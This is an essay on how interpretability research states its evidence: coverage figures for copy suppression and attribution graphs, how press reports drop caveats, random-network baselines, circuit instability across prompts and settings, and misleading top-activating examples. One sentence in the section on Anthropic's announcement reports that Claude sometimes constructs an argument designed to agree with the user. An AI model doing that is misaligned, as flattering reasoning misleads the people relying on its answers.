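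These results support calling copy suppression the head's main role, at least by the researchers' preferred measure. The introduction goes further and says copy suppression makes up "at least 76.9%" of the head's role. There is some reason to treat this figure as a minimum, because the ablation discards closely related behaviour, such as suppressing "prison" after "prisons". But the appendix also reports a figure of 45%, which is inconsistent with a literal reading of "at least".

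The version of *Copy Suppression* published at BlackboxNLP in 2024 is worded slightly more cautiously. Its title refers to a "motif" in attention heads instead of "an attention head", and its abstract no longer mentions one main role across the entire training distribution. The abstract now attributes the 76.9% to "this motif alone", but the introduction keeps both "main role" and "at least 76.9%".

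*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a later online guide to matching claims with evidence, changes what the percentage means. It defines coverage only as a share of cases, describing the head as having an impact on 76.9% of "a curated prompt distribution" and the rest as the "23.1% of cases where copy suppression is not the operating mechanism". But the percentage was measured on OpenWebText, a broad collection of web text, and the 23.1% is the part of the effect left unexplained, which could be spread over every prediction. The guide's general advice to state what an explanation leaves out is sound, but its suggested rewording of this claim would replace a correct description with a wrong one.

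### What attribution graphs leave out

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method for tracing how a model arrives at a particular token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers using a few active features at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.
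2. Put the transcoder in place of the feed-forward layers. The result is a "replacement model", which keeps the original attention layers.
3. For a given prompt, add a correction for everything the replacement gets wrong and hold the attention weights fixed, so that the outputs match the original exactly.
4. Draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each feature contributes to other features and to the output. Remove the less important parts and group similar features by hand.
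5. Suppress or boost features in the original model to check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Something goes missing at most of these steps, and the researchers measured much of it.

| Source of loss | What the researchers report |
|---|---|
| Imperfect reconstruction of the feed-forward layers | An error of about 11.5% in a small 18-layer model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Using the replacement model without corrections | The same top prediction as the original on 50% of selected prompts, for the 18-layer model |
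| Removing less important parts of the graph | With a tenth of the nodes, the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour |
| Predicting what happens when a feature changes | Reasonably accurate one layer later, much worse after many layers |
| Simplifying the graph into a diagram | Not measured |

The introduction to *Circuit Tracing* gives the second figure as a match in "~50% of cases" without naming the model, so a reader could easily assume it applies to Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the reconstruction error is almost twice as large. The researchers also selected the prompts, using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to filter out "boring" ones. Agreement might well be higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens.

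The last row matters most to a casual reader, because the papers mainly discuss the simplified diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for. The diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about maths, so a low score could be misleading. That is a reasonable defence, but the most visible part of the work still has no coverage figure.

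The correction guarantees the exact match in step 3, so the match does not show that the graph explains the output. In the graph, the correction appears as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. When the researchers traced Claude's refusal of a garbled request for password-stealing software, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so they could not find where the refusal came from. Fixed attention causes a different failure. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude answered "B". The graph showed that this answer came from a feature that marks the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Circuit Tracing* presents both failures in detail, which gives readers a much clearer idea of the method's limits than an error percentage alone.

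In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Near the start, they report that their graphs provide "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". This is a share of cases, based on their own judgment of what was satisfying, and they call it difficult to quantify precisely. They also report that even the successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, which is closer to a share of effect. A prompt drawn at random from those they tried would therefore have about a one-in-four chance of a satisfying explanation, and that explanation would still be partial.

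Lindsey and colleagues disclose a success rate earlier than most interpretability papers do, but some of their wording is still stronger than their evidence. They describe their case studies as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. Yet they also write in the introduction that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally, which is a claim about frequency.

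The best-known finding in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", that Claude plans rhymes, is also a partial result. Claude completed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, and suppressing them made it write a line ending in "habit" instead. This is good evidence of planning in that poem. In a note, the researchers report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They can't tell whether Claude was not planning in the other half or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word, so the figure is not an estimate of how often Claude plans.

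### What reached the announcement and the press

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's announcement of the two papers, lists three main findings. It says that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a space shared between languages and that "on occasion" it gives an argument designed to agree with the user. The third finding, "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead", has no such hedge, though the announcement explains that the evidence for it comes from poetry. In its example, the planned word is the seventh in the line.

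The announcement also states clearly that the method "only captures a fraction of the total computation", even on short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the resulting circuits. But Anthropic left out the two success rates, as did three news reports published at the time.

| | Insight on a quarter of prompts | Planned words in half of poems | Only part of the computation captured | Attention not explained |
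|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Near the start | In a note | Near the start | In the method overview |
| Anthropic's announcement | Absent | Absent | Before the detailed findings | Absent |
| *Fortune* | Absent | Absent | Near the end | Near the end |
| *Time* | Absent | Absent | Near the end | Absent |
| VentureBeat | Absent | Absent | Near the end | Absent |

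Kahn's (2025) *Fortune* article, *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, opens with researchers claiming a "fundamental breakthrough" in understanding "exactly how" language models work. It also extends the findings from Claude to "probably most other LLMs", although the researchers had studied only Anthropic's models. However, Kahn explains the attention problem, which the announcement omits, and devotes two paragraphs to limits.

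Perrigo writes in the *Time* article *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* that the tool let researchers see "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active. That description is hard to reconcile with a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Researchers can read all of the original network's numbers, but the features and circuits come from an imperfect substitute for it. Perrigo later quotes Anthropic's caveat that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and notes that the researchers still cannot see much of what happens inside the model.

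VentureBeat quotes the same caveat. It also quotes the Anthropic researcher Joshua Batson as saying of planning, "This is probably happening all over the place." Batson presented this as a guess, but a reader without the figure for poems has nothing to compare it with.

All three outlets kept the announcement's main caveat, so the coverage was not simply careless. The most likely reason they left out the figure of "about a quarter of the prompts" is that the announcement left it out too. The announcement's phrase, "a fraction of the total computation", is also a weaker warning, because it suggests an incomplete view of every prompt rather than frequent failure to reach a satisfying explanation.

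### Announcements that include more than the abstract

A company's announcement can also be more informative than the abstract of the paper it promotes. In October 2025 Anthropic published Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which tests whether models can detect changes to their own internal activity. Lindsey added a direction representing a concept to a model's activity, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1 performed best, succeeding in about 20% of trials under the most favourable settings.

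The title doesn't indicate that the best model usually failed. The abstract limits the result to "certain scenarios" and calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent", but it gives no success rate. The announcement has a milder title, *Signs of introspection in large language models*, and includes the 20% success rate.

The 20% success rate is evidence of a real effect, because a model guessing among many possible concepts would rarely name the right one. But Lindsey injected concepts at the layer and strength that worked best, so the rate would be lower under other settings. The evidence supports saying that Claude can sometimes identify an injected concept. Summarizing it as "Claude is aware of its internal states" leaves out the failures and the artificial setting.

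Papers on sparse autoencoders can report a comparable figure for how much the autoencoder's reconstruction worsens a model's predictions. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When the reconstruction replaced those activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The abstract gives the number of features but not this drop in performance, which OpenAI's announcement lists among the limitations.

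The loss is easier to judge in terms of computing power than as "loss recovered", the more common measure, because an autoencoder can score close to 100% on that measure and still make a strong model perform like a much weaker one.

### Summary tables

Tables that summarise many papers have even less room than abstracts to state the limits of a result. They let readers compare results quickly and notice missing evidence, but a short entry can leave unclear what researchers tested.

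*Case Study*, a review of the copy suppression paper on the same website as the guide, grades the work on more than 20 criteria with entries such as "Pass", "Partial" and "Not tested". Some entries are useful. They show at a glance that the researchers did not report confidence intervals or try ablations of intermediate strength. Others are misleading:

- **Other models:** The review's entry is "Not tested. GPT-2 Small only." But an appendix to the paper describes the same attention test on every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly oppose the right answer on the indirect object task. The researchers also found weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia models, though they did not work out the mechanism in either case. "Partly tested" would have been accurate.
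- **Separation from a baseline:** The review awards a pass because the head lowers the logits of copied tokens and most heads do not. A reader who sees only the pass won't learn that many other heads score above 50% on the paper's main measure.

A one-line label can cause the same trouble. The guide has a table of sources that reduces the whole copy suppression paper to the head's "impact on 76.9% of a curated distribution". With the missing columns restored, and turned on its side to fit, that row would look like this:

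| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component and model | One attention head in GPT-2 small |
| Text | OpenWebText |
| Claim | Copy suppression reproduces most of the head's direct effect |
| Measure | KL divergence, compared with replacing the direct effect by its average |
| Score | 76.9% |
| Score on other measures | 82% for average loss, 45% for the size of each change in loss |
| Spread | 88.1% on the 1% of predictions that the head affects most, generally lower on the rest |
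| Comparison | Above 50% for many other late heads |
| Other models | Similar attention in GPT-2 medium, weaker signs in Pythia |
| Unexplained | When the head suppresses copying, and how strongly |

A survey of fifty papers could not give each one this much space, but just two columns, one for the text and one for the measure, would have prevented the confusion between effect and cases. Labels for algorithms need similar care. A table that lists "trigonometric identities" as the mechanism for modular addition leaves out the dispute over whether networks use the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

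Leaderboards avoid some of these problems. In the *MIB* benchmark, Mueller and colleagues score each method on named tasks and models, with shared prompts and formulas, so readers can compare methods more safely than across separate papers. Bold type marks the best scores, but the best method may still work poorly, so someone choosing a method to build on would need the scores as well as the ranking. For example, distributed alignment search did best overall at locating the quantities a model computes with, but its accuracy averaged only 52% on carrying the 1 in Llama-3.1 8B.

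## Random baselines, sampling error and analysts' choices

A score can be correctly calculated and fully reported and still mislead readers. The same method might produce a similar score on a network that has learned nothing. It might also find a different circuit when run on another batch of similar prompts or with equally reasonable settings. Since 2024, several groups have measured how often these problems occur.

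### Testing against random networks

In a well-known brain-imaging study, a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar false findings on neural networks with random weights, and it describes a test to catch them. Researchers make several copies of the network with the same design but random weights, then apply the same method to each copy. With B copies, the p-value is:

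p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomized copies scores as high as the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. If one does, p is 2/21, or about 0.095. A low p-value means that the method would rarely give a random network such a high score.

Probes are often compared with guessing, which is much easier to beat than a probe trained on a random network. Even a random network turns each word into a consistent, distinguishable pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "wonderful" goes with good reviews and the pattern for "awful" with bad ones, although the network itself has learned nothing.

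The researchers repeated three probing experiments with both comparisons. Two used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and the third used Pythia-160m, a small model whose training data is public.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Better at every layer, with large effects | Not significantly better at any layer |
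| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Better, most of all in the middle layers | Significantly better only in the middle layers, with much smaller effects |
| A place's latitude and longitude | Pythia-160m | Much better | Significantly better by the final layers |

The first result shows that a probe's success on film reviews is poor evidence that BERT learned anything, even when the probe does much better than guessing. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger experiment might detect it.

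In the third experiment, the researchers kept Pythia's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that process them. R², the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe predicts, was about 0.45 for the word vectors alone and fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. (An earlier version of the paper printed 0.12 for the word vectors, which is inconsistent with a fall to 0.38.) The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random networks. This multiple is large mainly because the random networks hardly differed from one another. The results support the claim that Pythia's layers add some spatial information, but most of what the probe reads was already in the word vectors.

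What a random baseline tests depends on what the researchers randomise. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference, while randomising all the weights except the word vectors tests whether the later layers add anything. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe can fit noise. The researchers call a comparison with random networks a low bar, since a probe can beat that baseline by reading information that the model never uses.

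They also show a simpler error. They fed 300 review sentences to a fully random BERT and tested many parts of its activity for a correlation with sentiment. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, as some will whenever researchers run many tests. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove these findings but not the probing results, because those effects are large compared with guessing.

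### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how easily a language model can explain its features. The language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description. It then looks at passages with certain words marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. If it usually decides correctly, the feature counts as interpretable.

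Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. To make sure that the test could fail, they gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the score dropped almost to chance.

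The features differed more than the scores. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, whereas in the random models, features in every layer mostly responded to one token or a few. The score measures how well a description fits a feature, so a feature that responds only to the word "bank" can score well even in an untrained network, because it is easy to describe.

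In the smallest models, though, the random copies scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer network. Heap and colleagues also cite research in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Researchers can't use random models to check loss recovered, because a random model predicts text badly with or without the autoencoder.

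Heap and colleagues first titled their paper "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still cites it under that title. The new title is closer to the experiment because it makes a claim about the metrics rather than about what autoencoders can do. However, it omits the abstract's qualification that the scores are similar "in many settings".

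### When a map does the work

Tests that alter a network can also give high scores to random networks. In causal abstraction, researchers try to match each step of a proposed algorithm to part of a network's activity. They measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches that produce the predicted result. To find the matching part, they use an alignment map, which rewrites the activity in new coordinates. Distributed alignment search allows only linear maps, which can rotate the activity but not bend it.

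Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction the method can match any network to any algorithm, under fairly weak conditions. One condition is that different inputs produce different activity, so the activity identifies the input. In effect, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's next step itself, and convert the result back into activity that produces the required answer.

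Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in practice. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect object task in language models with random weights. They also matched the task's algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. A score of 100% here is therefore due almost entirely to the map rather than the model.

The proof doesn't apply to linear maps, but a search restricted to them would miss any information that a network stores in non-linear ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. They found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the complexity of the map a model needs may be more informative than the accuracy the map reaches. A paper that reports interchange intervention accuracy should at least give the type of map and the accuracy that the same type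 reaches on a random network. This check matters for linear methods too, since Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in a layer with random weights.

### Testing circuits

For circuits, the baseline can be a random set of components or connections in the trained network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections. Every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. But the researchers did not require the random connections to join up, so many of the sets probably had few complete paths from the input to the output. Random circuits made of complete paths would be harder to beat.

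Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed a broader set of statistical tests for how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. They tested six circuits from earlier work. The synthetic circuits, built into networks by hand, behaved as an ideal circuit should. The circuits discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. Because the synthetic circuits did well, impossibly strict tests can't explain the weaker results.

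### Resampling the prompts

Researchers find a circuit using a limited set of prompts, and another set might have led them to a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters each, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were the indirect object task, choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, and completing a range of years with a later year.

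Patching every connection separately is slow, so the researchers mostly used edge attribution patching. This method estimates each connection's effect from the model's gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes in activity. It then averages the estimates over the prompts and keeps the connections with the highest averages.

In GPT-2 small, they also calculated the exact effects for individual prompts. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half the mean effect. For example, a connection with an average effect of 0.10 might have a standard deviation of 0.05, so effects of 0.05 and 0.15 would both be ordinary. With the faster estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

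An average can still be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to identify the strongest connections but not to rank connections with similar scores. The cutoff causes the problem, because a tiny difference in score can determine whether a connection is included.

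Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to see how whole circuits change with the prompts. They made 100 new prompt sets, each the same size as the original, by drawing prompts at random from the original set and returning each one before drawing the next. Each new set repeats some of the original prompts and omits about a third. They found a circuit with each set and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They also tried new prompts from the same kind of generator and paraphrases of the original prompts.

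| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Share of connections in common, for circuits of equal size | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 72% | 44% |
| New prompts | 0.790 | 88% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% | 15% |

Reusing old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did, because a bootstrap set has fewer distinct prompts and so behaves like a smaller dataset. The researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for verb agreement, so the rows are not fully comparable. The circuits for that task were often poor. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, their output differed from the full model's on about three quarters of the prompts, so leaving the task out probably makes the last row look better.

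The disagreement rates also make the bootstrap result weaker evidence about published circuits. Most researchers would not present a circuit as an explanation if its answer differed from the model's 44% of the time. A more faithful circuit might be more stable, but the averages are not enough to tell.

Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference to stability. Méloux and colleagues conclude that reliable circuits are harder to find in more capable models. Their comparison supports this only weakly, because the models differ in design and training data as well as size. The researchers also treat all connections as equally important, and they acknowledge that a circuit could have a stable core even if its outer parts keep changing.

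### Changing the settings

Two researchers using the same model and prompts can still choose different settings. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model and used the Jaccard index to measure each circuit's overlap with a median circuit. The index stayed at or above 0.53 for verb agreement but fell to 0.086 for the year task and 0.071 for the indirect object task. The circuits for the indirect object task had only 3 to 12 connections, so replacing one or two of them could change the index a lot.

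Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the settings far more systematically, using GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. The study follows the psychologists' method of multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible combination of choices instead of picking one. Mahale took all the options from published software and preregistered the plan, which means committing to it publicly before running the main analysis. The seven choices were:

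- the objective used to search for a circuit;
- what to put in place of ablated activity;
- how to corrupt the prompts;
- how to score a circuit;
- how good the score must be;
- which version of the prompts to use;
- the random seed, which here selects the prompts.

The plan contained 18,480 combinations. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required score.

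Mahale's practical concern was the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems. A fixed program therefore turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file. Each statement gives the layers where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the circuits, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%.

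The flip rate is the probability that two combinations chosen at random lead to different statements. If N combinations produce statements, and n of them produce a particular one, then:

flip rate = 1 − [sum over all statements of n(n − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

Suppose ten analysts study a model, and six report early layers, three report late layers and one reports middle layers. The sum is 6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0 = 36, and N(N − 1) is 10×9 = 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 36/90, or 60%. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because 27 of the 45 pairs of analysts disagree.

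The flip rate across the 7,561 combinations was 73.2%, and the highest possible rate with the nine statements that occurred is about 89%. Mahale then removed possible sources of disagreement and compared some of the results with random circuits of the same sizes.

| Pairs compared | What the statement covers | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Layers and size | 73.2% | 67.7% |
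| Same scoring metric | Layers and size | 59.4% | – |
| All | Layers only | 57.3% | – |
| Same circuit size | Layers and size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same circuit size | Layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits were more stable overall than random ones, so the discovery methods are finding something real about the model. The discovered circuits look less stable in the first row because every random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all the heads and feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small, and all such circuits therefore produce the same statement.

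The 27.1% combines circuit sizes with very different flip rates. By Mahale's counts, about 89% of the same-size pairs are circuits with either 10 connections or 10,000. Circuits with 10,000 connections always led to the same statement. Among circuits with up to 2,000 connections, the flip rate for layers and size together ranged from 34% to 58%, depending on the size. A reader who wants a small, understandable circuit can therefore expect disagreement more often than 27.1% of the time.

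Other features of the study probably exaggerate the disagreement. About a third of the surviving circuits have only 10 connections, and circuits that small gave the right name about 51% of the time, which is close to chance. Every setting came from published software, but a competent analyst would probably reject circuits that perform this poorly.

Mahale's rule also discarded combinations very unevenly, rejecting 77.9% of those that used one scoring metric and only 0.3% of those that used another. The second metric was meant to account for a quarter of the results but accounted for 52%. A different rule for accepting circuits could have produced a noticeably different flip rate.

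Making all analysts use the same random seed reduced the flip rate by only 0.09 percentage points, while making them use the same scoring metric reduced it by 13.8 points. This is consistent with the bootstrap results, because a statement about layers can stay the same while individual connections change. The small reduction doesn't prove that the choice of prompts is harmless, since the other six settings still varied and caused most of the disagreement.

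The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it by August 2026. The 95% interval around the main figure, 72.5% to 73.8%, describes uncertainty within this set of combinations and does not apply to other models.

### An overlap created by list order

Researchers also make choices when they compare finished circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in simple logic proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero to see whether the two used the same parts.

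Sheng and Fu first ranked the attention heads in each model by how many of the circuit's connections they carried, then compared the top ten. On proofs that both models got right, the mean Jaccard index was 0.666, which suggests considerable overlap. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by list order. The order was the same for both models, so the program kept picking the same heads. When they broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028.

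The abstract first posted in July 2026 described the set of selected heads as stable. The revised abstract says that the overlap falls sharply when the program breaks ties at random. This reversal required no change to the models or the extracted circuits.

However, low overlap between two models' heads is weak evidence that the models work differently. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and swapping two heads together with all their weights doesn't change the network's behaviour, so two models could use equivalent heads that have different numbers.

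Sheng and Fu also compared groups of connections, defined by layer and type instead of by individual head. On the same proofs, the overlap was 0.163, close to the 0.155 they got by sampling groups at random according to their scores. When they extracted a circuit repeatedly from one model, the overlap rose to between 0.78 and 0.80, only slightly above the random baseline of 0.75 to 0.77 for the 75% sparse model.

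How to interpret a Jaccard index therefore depends on the number of candidates and the sizes of the selections. When there are few candidates, two random selections can overlap heavily. GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible connections in Mahale's analysis, and two random circuits of 200 connections would have an index of about 0.003. The same study's mean overlap of 0.14 is far above chance, but that mean includes comparisons between very large and very small circuits. A circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 can't have an index above 0.001, even if the larger one contains the smaller.

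One broader result was more robust. Sheng and Fu compared models that had gone through different training before reinforcement learning and ranked them by circuit size. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how the circuit represents attention, but part of it changed when they allowed a larger loss in performance.

### Whether different circuits perform the same computation

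Circuits can differ because a model has several ways to get the same result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives either 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, each copy the input. The output is 1 if either unit is 1.

If a researcher sets B to zero, the output is still correct because A carries the signal, and the reverse is also true. A circuit containing only A is therefore perfectly faithful, as is one containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest doesn't settle the choice. Researchers can separate the candidates with a further intervention. When the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts every such result. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will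 separate the candidates.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* presents the fullest evidence that different circuits can do the same job. The researchers gave five Pythia models random sequences in which a pattern repeats, as in "A B C D … A B C", where the correct next token is D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. In each model, they extracted three circuits for each of four frequency bands and three for a mixture, for a total of 75 across the five models.

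In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, most of the difference between circuits for different token-frequency bands came from repeating the extraction, not from token frequency. The mean Jaccard index was 0.366 between circuits for different bands and 0.385 between circuits for the same band.

The researchers then took connections that appeared in only one band's circuits and added them to the connections common to all the bands. These extra connections helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own band, depending on the model. If they did something special for rare tokens, for example, they should have helped much less with common ones. The researchers also swapped internal activity between bands and found that it was interchangeable.

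To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorised answer after another. In the six models where direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, the tests found differences in both structure and function.

The abstract makes the shared mechanism sound more complete than some of the results suggest. It reports that a core shared by most bands recovers at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The connections shared by every band recover only 14% to 71%, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Circuits also did not always transfer well. In the largest model, circuits for rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on common ones, but circuits for common tokens were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute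 this to the circuits for rarer tokens being larger.

Mahale argues that the same explanation cannot account for the disagreement in *Explanation Multiplicity*. If the circuits performed the same computation, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, barely above chance. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

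This is good evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable as a group, but weaker evidence that they use different mechanisms. The smallest circuits are barely more accurate than guessing, so which inputs they get right would be close to random whatever the model does. The largest are right about 95% of the time, so kappa depends on a few errors, and those could differ because the circuits are incomplete in different ways.

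The two studies also examined different kinds of circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the main extraction settings fixed, and most of its circuits recover at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale changed the settings and kept many circuits that hardly work. Both results could be correct if good circuits from one method share a mechanism and circuits from very different settings do not.

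If different circuits do perform the same computation, claims about function are safer than claims about location. For example, it could be true that Pythia continues repeated sequences by copying the token that followed last time, whichever circuit a researcher extracts. But it would still be wrong to say that Pythia does this with a particular set of 2,000 connections, because another run would find a different 2,000. Mahale's statements about early and late layers are claims about location, so a shared computation would not make them consistent.

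## Hand-picked examples and public demonstrations

Random baselines and repeated runs show whether a score would hold under other reasonable choices. But much of what persuades readers of interpretability papers is hand-picked examples. Researchers choose a behaviour to study, prompts on which the model shows it, and a few features or circuits to display. When they name a feature, they often look only at the texts that activate it most strongly.

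Large dictionaries make it easy to hand-pick clear examples. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, roughly 65% of which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. If only one in a thousand of the rest had a clear meaning, the researchers would still have almost 12,000 good examples to choose from.

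### Why the top 20 examples can mislead

In a hypothetical example, a feature is active on 10,000 tokens in a collection of text, and a researcher wants to know whether it represents bridges.

| Activity | Tokens | Share about bridges | Tokens about bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (about 10) | 200 | 98% | 196 |
| Medium (about 4) | 1,800 | 60% | 1,080 |
| Weak (about 1) | 8,000 | 20% | 1,600 |
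| All | 10,000 | 29% | 2,876 |

Even if the top 20 examples are no more likely than the other strong ones to be about bridges, there is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that all 20 are. The researcher would probably call this a bridge feature, although 71% of the tokens that activate it have nothing to do with bridges. A random sample of 20 from the whole range would contain about six examples related to bridges.

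Counting every token equally is a little unfair, because strong activity usually affects the model's output more than weak activity does. Weighting each token by its activity raises the share about bridges, but only to 46%.

Bricken and colleagues published real figures of this kind for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 98% of the tokens when the feature's activity was above 5, 25% when it was barely active, and 81% over the whole range. This feature is therefore much purer than the invented one, but a reader who saw only the top examples could not tell them apart.

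Top examples also can't show how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present. The Arabic feature stayed inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different feature was active. Templeton and colleagues say this property, called sensitivity, was harder to measure because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of texts about a concept. As a basic check on a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, they used the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. In every language, that feature had the highest average activation.

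### One neuron, three meanings

The choice of text matters as much as the choice of examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each set alone would have suggested a clear but different name for the neuron.

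To see how common this was, the researchers mixed sets of ten top sentences with sets of ten random ones. Two annotators read each set and noted any pattern. The annotators knew which collection each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
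| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences are real, since random sentences rarely produced a pattern that both annotators saw. But random directions did as well as neurons at producing patterns, so a readable pattern is no evidence that the model uses a particular neuron to represent a concept. At least one annotator saw a pattern in just over half of the sets of random sentences, which is a good reason to use more than one annotator.

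Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to belong to one cluster. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, so the cluster farthest along the same direction differs between collections.

The study reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of sentences. This average is rough. The paper says the annotators covered 25 neurons, but the counts for the separate collections add up to 25, so they probably covered 25 sets of sentences from fewer neurons. The study also examined only neurons and random directions in one model. Autoencoder features might be more consistent across collections.

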